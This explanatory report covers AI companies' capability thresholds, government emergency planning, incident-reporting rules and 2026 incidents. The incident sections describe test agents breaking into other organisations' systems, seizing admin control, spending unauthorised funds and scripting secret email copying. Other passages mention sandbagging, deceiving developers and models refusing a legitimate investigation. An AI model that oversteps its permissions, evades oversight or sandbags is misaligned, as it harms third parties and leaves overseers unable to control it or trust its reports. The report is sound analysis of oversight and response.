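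Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful companies would set the pace. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and those of three competitors carry 2% each, all independent. The combined risk is 6.8%. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the combined risk falls to 5.9%. If Anthropic's absence raises each competitor's risk to 2.5%, the combined risk rises to 7.3%. The argument for continuing depends on comparisons like this one, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the actual numbers.

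The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing the remaining absolute risk and explaining why the benefits justify it. If the decision to proceed rests largely on what competitors are doing, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk, but the policy itself calls only for an assessment of the level of risk.

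The same page states that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it held back the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive called this a proactive step, not a response to a specific risk. A company can thus pause without a threshold, but its freedom to pause does not give outsiders a commitment they can hold it to when it chooses to continue.

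### Whether outsiders can tell that a model has crossed a line

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to similar evidence. Testers had given their models a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed them in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the policy did not require any precautions on account of the model's cyber abilities, though Anthropic may have taken some anyway.

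Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold. A model would trigger extra safeguards if it completed the full attack even once within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and a preset number of attempts. No model before 2026 had managed this. The budget has to be fixed because models do better with more tokens, and their performance had not levelled off at 100 million.

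An independent laboratory could run this test, which is a large improvement on a company's private judgement. But with only ten attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing every attempt and staying below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues try to guard against the opposite error, a lucky success, by requiring the lower confidence bound on the success rate to exceed zero. However, under their statistical method a single success meets that requirement, so the precaution has no effect.

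They also tried to convert the companies' thresholds into dollars. Starting from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, they calculated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what public release allows. They present these figures as illustrations, since they chose most of the inputs and the baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About 73% of the added harm comes from ordinary crime such as phishing, so the total is a poor measure of the chance of a single disaster. It also leaves out any benefit from AI-assisted defence.

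Outsiders need to know both what a model can do and how well its developer restricts it. Judging the restrictions requires data on how often banned users get accounts, how often people trick the model into helping, and how well the company protects the weights. Auditors can get this data only if the company or the law gives them access. Anterola and colleagues therefore call their cyber minimum partly verifiable but not yet enforceable. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number, even though the companies' lower thresholds are worded similarly.

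### What experts want from thresholds

The OECD and Oxford survey by Schuett and colleagues suggests broad support for thresholds that outsiders can verify. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, the researchers sent 98 statements to 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's AI network and 111 AI researchers outside it. The 166 who took part rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and 116 finished the questionnaire.

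Participants generally wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and they wanted several groups to set them together, not companies or governments alone. They worried that companies would underestimate risks to stay below a limit, and that nobody had reliable methods for estimating them. Most wanted a company to disclose publicly when a model exceeded any threshold, but participants disagreed about what else the company should do, how many tiers there should be and how to justify the tiers.

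The disagreement about what to do after a threshold is crossed is a serious gap, because an if-then commitment with no agreed response only requires reporting the crossing. The survey also polled volunteers at a single point in time, before companies had designated any model High or Critical in cyber. It is better evidence of what experts thought a good threshold should be than of whether existing thresholds work.

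### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger begins

Even a verifiable threshold helps only if companies respect it when restraint is costly. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They put people in groups of ten and gave each player 20 chips, ten worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Players could keep their chips or contribute them to the group, and each contributed chip paid every player in the group €0.05. In the basic version, each player lost €15 from a separate fund if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Players could propose a group target and pledge contributions beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

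If the other nine players contribute 135 chips, the tenth can prevent the loss by contributing 15. This costs €6 and saves €15, so it pays to cooperate as long as the others do. Groups that knew the danger point usually avoided it. Telling players that the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 made little difference.

Cooperation collapsed when the danger point could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Once a group has contributed 100, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The player who gives the chip gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the €0.05 return, but many of the chips cost €1. The group as a whole gains €2 from each chip, so everyone would be better off if all the players gave everything, yet each is better off holding back. In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation often survived slight uncertainty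 about the danger point but almost always failed once the uncertainty passed a certain level.

AI developers are in the uncertain version of the game, since nobody knows how capable a model must be, or how weak its safeguards, before a catastrophe follows. Their position is worse than the players' in some respects. One careless developer might cause a disaster however cautious the others are, whereas a generous player could make up for a mean one because their contributions were added together. Developers also gain from being first, which the players did not. But there are only a few leading developers, they deal with each other repeatedly, and governments can inspect and punish them.

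The experiments support the claim that vague danger points weaken voluntary restraint, but they do not show that publishing a precise capability threshold would restore it. In the basic game, players who missed the target automatically lost €15. A developer that crosses an agreed threshold on a hacking test loses nothing unless the threshold happens to coincide with the real danger or somebody imposes a penalty. A law that fined developers for missing a common minimum would be closer to the version of the game in which people cooperated.

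### The charge of unwarranted confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that AI companies' safety frameworks make the companies seem to understand the risks better than they do. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They reviewed five frameworks issued between late 2023 and early 2025, none of which stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or described a process for assigning probabilities to risks.

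Part of their criticism is that companies often treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it only shows the least it can do. Users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities, and a capable model might deliberately underperform, so a model that a company has placed below a threshold may actually be above it. Collman and colleagues quote sentences in which companies say that models "pose" a risk or "reach" a level, and add the missing words "we assess".

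In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. But it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that companies should report a large uncertainty when they understand a risk poorly, rather than leave the risk out. They want companies to publish numerical estimates that include unknown hazards, even if the numbers are guesses.

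This criticism is right that the modelled share is below one. The proposed remedy is weaker, because a guess about unknown hazards can look as authoritative as a measurement, though a very wide range would at least show how uncertain the guess is. Collman and colleagues expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligent AI, so they would probably reject any estimate low enough to justify continuing.

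Karnofsky's defence is that companies should commit to safeguards before thorough research is done, since they were not going to wait for that research before building more powerful models. He argues that they should publish educated guesses about where to set thresholds, which others can then test and improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that explicit thresholds can push developers to evaluate models rigorously and demonstrate that the models are safe.

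Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is a good test of this defence. Until May 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced, expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. Anterola and colleagues recount that in April Anthropic conceded that the threshold, read literally, already covered many models. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 did not pose the danger the threshold was meant to capture, and said it would probably revise the wording.

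To cross the new threshold, adopted on 26 May, a model must be able to substitute for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold.

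The new wording is more specific and probably easier to test, and outsiders can compare it with the old wording because Anthropic publishes both versions and logs the changes. The defence succeeds to that extent. But Anthropic corrected its own threshold after its models had arguably crossed it, and the correction left them below it. No outsider had the power to hold Anthropic to the old wording or to decide whether Mythos 5 met the new one.

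Anthropic's policy gives outsiders a limited role. About once a year, the company commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound. A full external review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust requests one. In its recommendations for the industry, however, Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

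## Plans, scenario studies and official guidance for AI emergencies

A company that follows its own capability thresholds knows which safeguards to add as its models become more dangerous. If those safeguards fail, people outside the company may have to find the model, cut it off and repair the damage. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither company policies nor reporting laws specify the government's role in that response. Several groups of researchers have begun to draft the missing plans.

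### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

The most systematic attempt is the pilot of capability-based planning that Mengesha and colleagues published in August 2026. They began with four classes of threat: loss of control over an AI system, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. Within each class, they chose three either-or questions and looked for a published scenario to fit each combination of answers. For cyber attacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI's abilities, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations per class, so the four classes could have produced 32 scenarios. The paper gives both 28 and 29 as the number in the resulting library.

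They then listed 65 government capabilities, each an action and a target, such as containing a model already in public use. To rate a capability, they went through a scenario moment by moment and asked whether the need for it had arisen, whether a well-meaning government would know it should act, and whether the action could still reach its target. They rated the capability's effect at the first moment when all three answers were yes. Suppose a government learns that a model has escaped only after the model has copied itself to ten data centres. The power to shut down one data centre would then score poorly, even if a shutdown an hour earlier would have ended the incident.

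Each rating had five parts. Three were yes-or-no judgements: whether the scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it because nothing could replace it. The other two were three-point scales for effectiveness and side effects. The lowest level of side effects meant that using the capability took only money and effort. The highest meant harm that would last for years or fall on people who had been in little danger.

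Mengesha and colleagues wrote five decision rules instead of adding these ratings into a total score. For each rule, they calculated the share of scenarios in which a capability qualified.

| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It has at least a partial effect and no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It has at least a partial effect and costs only money and effort |
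| Load-bearing | It has at least a partial effect and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

### Coordination almost everywhere, containment when it counts

Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, led the ranking under nearly every rule. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions counted in just one of the 28 scenarios (4%). Containing a model in public use counted in nine (32%), the most of any capability. Coordination therefore helps in most crises but is rarely decisive, while containment helps in fewer crises but matters more in those.

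Loss-of-control scenarios needed the most complete preparation. In some of them, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated were indispensable. If 12 capabilities each work 90% of the time, independently, all 12 work at once only 28% of the time. Making one of them perfect raises that to just 31%, so a government gains little by perfecting one and neglecting the rest. The biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities, so partial preparation would be more useful there.

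Governments would also find it harder to improvise a response to a loss of control than to a biological or cyber attack, which existing institutions could partly handle. Mengesha and colleagues put the gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyber attacks. Scenarios that threatened human existence added only four capabilities to those already useful in lesser global catastrophes, and all four were forms of containment.

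Mengesha and colleagues stress that these results are provisional. They did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. Rating all 65 once against each of 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments. They tried using language models as additional raters, but say that such ratings first need to be checked against expert judgement.

The method may also favour coordination. Four of the five rules count a capability when it has at least a partial effect and meets one other main condition, so a capability that often helps a little should do well under all four. The ranking changed under the remaining rule, which has a stricter test of effectiveness. The raters also assumed that everything a capability relied on was missing and that everything relying on it was available. They therefore rated coordination as if containment tools were available, but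 rated containment as if nobody was coordinating it.

Their main practical advice does not depend on the ranking being right. They want governments to name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check their working relationships with AI companies, cloud providers and foreign regulators. Both steps are cheap, and a government could take them before agreeing on any probabilities.

### Comparing plans before the emergency

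Even a well-prepared government depends on what others do. Mengesha has separately proposed a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would publish scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would then compare the plans.

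In a hypothetical case, a developer's plan for an escaped model relies on a cloud company switching off rented machines within an hour. But the cloud company plans to wait for a court order, and the court has no judge on duty overnight. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, so nobody would notice the conflict until the model escaped one evening.

Mengesha suggests rewarding companies for good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing facilities or eligibility for government contracts. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, so that companies and agencies could not easily shape them in their own favor. A first version would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions in an imagined crisis.

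Mengesha acknowledges that a company can file a plan it has no ability or intention to carry out, and officials may then feel safer than they are. Tabletop exercises would catch only part of this problem. A manager can say in a meeting that the company would revoke every credential within ten minutes, but only a live drill would reveal that it takes three hours. If good plans earn rewards, the authority should base those rewards on how companies perform in live drills rather than on the plans they file.

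### Plans for losing control of an AI system

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, studies one class of emergency in more depth. It divides the response into detection, escalation and containment, and assigns tasks in each to developers and governments. It finds no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test. Firewalls and malware scanners may not be enough to contain an advanced system, especially if it gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

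They recommend an agreed definition of loss of control, tracking of computing resources, protection for whistleblowers, and escalation procedures that developers practise regularly. They also recommend that developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures, though a usable plan would need a specific response time.

Other work addresses the missing threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes a warning framework with five severity levels, meant to help policymakers recognise when to pause and intervene. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. No response plan can restore control in the second case, so the paper calls for immediate investment in limiting what an AI system could attack. A water company might, for example, disconnect its pumps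 from the internet. The distinction is useful for planning budgets but harder to use during an incident, when officials may not know which kind they are facing.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a simulated meeting of the US president's senior national security advisers during a "robot insurgency". The participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, resilient infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. This suggests that senior officials would not want to design a response from scratch, but four discussions of an invented crisis cannot show that any of these measures would work.

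National studies have examined who would be in charge. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, summarises a 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on the UK's readiness for AI security incidents such as attacks on infrastructure and misuse by criminals. The report extends the planning to incidents in which humans remain in control of the AI. In the United States, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended making the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead agency for AI risks, and preparing contingency plans so that officials could act faster. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the RAND and British studies each examine one kind of threat closely and leave out the others. The complaint is fair, but the pilot covers four kinds of threat in too little detail for anyone to carry out a response.

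### A catalogue of safeguards without probabilities

Developers can also choose safeguards without a scenario library. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Alexander Gutfraind and Vicki Bier use a catalogue of more than 100 strategies collected from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. These strategies work without a probabilistic risk assessment.

The catalogue has five overlapping categories. Structural strategies include fail-safe designs, and reactive ones include alarms that respond to anything unusual. Formal methods guide engineers through a systematic search for faults. A fourth group, which includes setting up decoys, deals with opponents who adapt. The last concerns decisions spread over months or years, such as releasing a product in cautious stages. Some of the strategies are rare in software, such as the "checkride", in which an experienced colleague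 must assess every new operator at work.

Gutfraind and Bier report one small case study, by Shi and Gutfraind, which aimed to reduce false answers from an existing system that used a language model to answer questions from a knowledge base. The reviewers considered 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or adopted another 31%. Evidently, a long checklist can help a competent team find ideas it has missed. But the study counted promising ideas and did not measure whether false answers fell. It also did not consider attackers, and one of its two authors had compiled the catalogue.

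A team that adopts too many strategies from the catalogue can make its system less safe. Gutfraind and Bier note that overlapping safety systems add complexity and can create new ways to fail, as happened at Three Mile Island. They also expect probabilistic methods to provide more benefit for the same resources once there are enough data to estimate how often things go wrong. On this view, general safeguards are most useful early in a technology's life, and probabilistic methods should gradually replace them for hazards that become common enough to measure.

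### Capability thresholds as alarms

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, first titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) try to fit capability thresholds into an emergency plan. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and in February 2025 a national plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the same four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

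The proposal builds on the if-then commitments that many companies already make. The developer repeats its tests at set intervals, and a model that crosses a threshold sets off an alarm before it has harmed anyone. If an emergency follows anyway, the developer suspends access to the model, and cloud companies cut off its access to the hardware it needs to spread. Afterwards, investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and staff rehearse past incidents and near misses.

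Most of the detail concerns the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Their alarm goes off when a model shows a dangerous ability, not when a dangerous event occurs. A model that crosses a threshold may do no harm for years, and a weaker model may cause an incident without setting off the alarm. The agents in the report's opening case got into another company's systems with a login key that an engineer had left in a file, and a test of their hacking ability might have shown nothing unusual.

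In early 2026, the Chinese government instead reacted to an event. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments, regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or business data. According to Zhang and colleagues, this fell far short of a catastrophe, but it is an example of officials limiting an AI system through their ordinary security powers, without using a capability threshold.

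### Deciding which incidents to escalate

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a set of rules would pick out the AI incidents that should be escalated to officials. An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether existing law excludes it, as it may for military uses. An incident that involves loss of control or another of the framework's immediate triggers is then escalated directly. Otherwise, the assessor groups the incident with others that share a root cause, rates the severity of the combined harm, and asks whether it could spread across borders or do permanent damage abroad. A near miss can still lead to an alert if it exposes a weakness that other systems share.

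Under these rules, five of the ten cases assessed called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was easy to classify. The grouping rule was important for sexualised deepfakes made with the Grok chatbot, which produced about 6,700 images an hour at its peak. Assessors might rate a single image as moderately serious, and would miss the scale of the harm if they judged each image separately.

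It is unclear whether the deepfake case meets the rules' minimum severity of 4 out of 5. Gomez and colleagues list it as escalated on that basis, but they also report that it did not reach 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions. The assessors must have relied on judgement to rate it 4 or higher, and other assessors might have decided differently. The test also used only ten notable cases, so it gives little idea of how many false alarms the rules would produce among thousands of ordinary complaints.

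Its most persuasive finding is that a developer can see that a model has given someone dangerous instructions but not what that person does next, while the police or a hospital may see the harm without knowing that AI was involved. Under a rule that applies only once harm is confirmed, developers would therefore have to report something they often cannot observe.

### Which reporting duties apply

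Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues write that it has applied since 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply. An EU law that entered into force on 27 July postponed those rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The postponement does not cover the separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models.

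| Rule | Who must report | Deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Depend on severity | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Under the Code of Practice, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | Applies now |
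| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

Companies that have not signed the EU's voluntary Code must show by other means that they comply with the Act, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

Most of the legal definitions cover an incident only once it has caused harm. In an April 2026 review of the law, Gomez and colleagues found that California required a report of stolen model weights only if the theft led to death, injury or property damage. The only trigger that did not depend on confirmed harm was a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. In the report's opening case, the agents entered another company's servers without injuring anyone, so California's law might not have required a report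 unless they had also deceived their developer. The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches might have applied.

Five days is soon enough for regulators to warn other companies and learn from the incident, but the agents would have finished copying the customers' data long before then. In a fast incident, these duties cannot replace a direct line between the developer, the victim and the cloud company.

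### Objections to building a response

Nobody has shown that any of these plans would reduce the harm from a severe AI incident. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures as uncertain and surveyed 24 US experts to identify the most promising. Expert opinion can reasonably guide which measures to try, but it doesn't show that they work. Supporters of response plans can reply that rare events make every approach hard to test, including numerical thresholds. They can at least use drills to measure parts of a response, such as how long it takes to revoke a credential. The pandemic record is still a reason for caution, because countries that scored well on preparedness did not reliably have fewer deaths.

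Companies may also decline to pay. Mengesha describes resilience as a public good, since one company bears the cost of something that benefits everyone. Suppose a response team costs $20 million a year and prevents $100 million in expected losses, but only $10 million of those losses would have fallen on the company funding it. The company would lose $10 million a year by funding the team, even though society would gain a net $80 million. A government could address this by funding the team itself or charging all developers a levy. This works less well across borders, where each government can leave the expense to the others.

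If developers know that somebody else will clean up after an incident, they may take less care. A response is still worthwhile if this effect is small enough. For example, one that prevents 30% of the harm from each incident leaves society better off unless incidents become at least 43% more frequent. Mengesha adds that a society with no capacity to respond must depend entirely on prevention, which will sometimes fail. A regulator can limit the danger by requiring the same safeguards from developers whether or not a response team exists. Nuclear regulators face the same problem when plant owners count portable generators as a safety measure to justify looser rules elsewhere.

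The civil liberties objection is harder to answer. Containment requires someone with the power to shut down data centres, compel cloud companies to act and perhaps disconnect essential services. A government could use a vaguely defined "AI emergency" to silence a service it disliked or punish a company. The problem is worse in the pilot because one of its four classes of threat is the concentration of power, and the government might be the one concentrating it. A do-no-harm rule would exclude the most disruptive powers, but containment was the capability most likely to change the course of a crisis.

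Legislators can narrow these powers without giving them up. A law could list the observations that justify a shutdown, limit a shutdown order to named systems, and require compensation for companies that had done nothing wrong. Requiring a judge's approval in advance would be the strongest protection, but getting that approval could take longer than the incident. An order that takes effect at once and lapses after three days unless a court renews it would allow a fast response, but a government could misuse it for up to three days.

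## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about response

Several incidents in 2026 tested parts of the response that emergency planners describe, such as noticing a problem, halting the system and telling the people affected. In each, agents that a developer was testing got into another organisation's computers. The table compares three of them, with days since the first break-in shown in brackets.

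| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 18 June | April or later |
| Developer noticed | 19 July (8) | By 12 August (55) | By 30 July |
| Developer connected it with its own agents | 20 July (9) | By 12 August (55) | By 30 July |
| Developer told the affected organisation | 20 July (9) | 10 September (84) | — |
| Containment | By 16 July at Hugging Face (5); from 19 July at OpenAI (8) | Portal offline on 15 September (89) | — |
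| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face (5); 21 July by OpenAI (10) | 24 September (98) | 30 July (up to 120) |

The Medicare break-in happened early on 19 June in Australian time, so a count that used only Australian dates would be a day shorter.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was.

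According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies compared evidence and connected the incidents the same day.

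OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to one of the cyber evaluations, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials that day, then fixed the weaknesses they had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again early on 8 July.

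These warnings came 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The first might have required escalation under the loss-of-control rule that Gomez and colleagues propose. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

The halt was also slow compared with the agents. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A halt within two and a half hours of the alert would probably have prevented that. At Hugging Face, the agents shared production credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted internal data. Few human teams could have intervened in time, but the agents went on to do much more over roughly two days, so a response within a few hours could still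 have prevented most of the damage.

### Eighty-four days before an email

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending accessed non-public files on a statistics portal. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

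OpenAI recorded the incident internally after 55 days, and the agency took the portal offline after 89. OpenAI found the activity only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. The government had not noticed it either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

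OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). A short warning on 12 August that an OpenAI model had used a flaw in the portal would have been enough for the agency to take the portal offline as a precaution.

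The agency accounted for the last five days of the delay. OpenAI had emailed a public tip-off inbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff read the message about 36 hours after it arrived, began validating it after the weekend, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They took the portal offline that evening.

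The agency's ordinary security procedure worked without any expertise in AI, as a hazard-agnostic procedure should. But staff graded the incident "low" based on its impact, so the procedure did not flag its unusual cause. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, the day a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had involved the institute. This mattered because OpenAI's agent had reached four Australian government systems, and people who recognised an AI incident would have had reason to ask whether other systems were affected.

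A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. If Australia had had the Code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches, and if this breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, which would have cut the delay from 84 days to 60. Only better detection could have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI became aware of the breach.

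### Incidents that took longer to come out

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. If the first breach happened at the beginning of April, it became public 120 days later. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and attention to that case may have encouraged other developers to check their own records.

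In another case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had known about its agents' posts for weeks. OpenAI said in a statement, included in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had regarded the episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and so had not handled it like the Hugging Face breach.

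On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare one. Incidents that affect a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". Delaying publication can be sensible while a flaw remains unfixed, because publicity could help criminals to exploit it, but this does not justify delaying a private warning to the organisation with the flaw.

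*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June and came to light months later. On 26 June, for example, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had authorised it to use, and OpenAI found out in September. OpenAI seems to have disclosed later incidents sooner, and one from 6 October was on the page within ten days. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a near miss that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened. An agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly but never ran them.

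The most recent incidents on a list always have short detection lags, so those lags are weaker evidence of faster detection than they seem. A list compiled in mid-October can include an October incident only if somebody found it within days. An October incident that took three months to find would not appear until January.

### Whether a threshold covered the incidents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had thresholds for cyber abilities, but they did not require safeguards at the stage when the Hugging Face attack happened. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. The framework required safeguards during development only for models classed as Critical, and OpenAI had not yet classed any model at that level. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. In the Medicare case, the agent was looking up health statistics, so a test of hacking ability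 would have seemed irrelevant.

The general hazard was publicly known. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has a section on loss of control. But none of the three cases had a published estimate of how often agents would break into other companies during tests. If a developer had put the chance at 1 in 1,000 per year, a single case in the first year would have been strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

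These incidents would not have crossed a limit on severe harm either, because they caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Such a limit is meant to exclude small losses, but the same containment failure could have done much more damage with a different target.

Capability thresholds contributed to the exposure. To know whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer has to measure the model's most dangerous abilities, which may require switching off safeguards. OpenAI's cyber evaluations were meant to measure such abilities. A company that relies on thresholds therefore needs to set up a way to halt its own tests before it starts them.

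### Measures that worked without a known cause

Of these cases, Hugging Face's response is the best evidence for hazard-agnostic backstops. Hugging Face closed the flaws the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It announced all this four days before anyone knew that the agents were OpenAI's. Knowing the attacker's identity would have helped to stop the attack at its source, but Hugging Face could clean up its own systems without it.

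Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, where it said such work would usually take days. It advises choosing and checking such a model before an incident. Safeguards against misuse can therefore obstruct a response unless somebody has arranged an exception or an alternative.

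Broad restrictions also worked better at OpenAI than narrow repairs. The fixes of 5 and 6 July addressed the weaknesses responders had found, but agents got out by another route. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the evaluation completely and initially cut off all outgoing network access from its research workloads, including those with no known connection to the attack.

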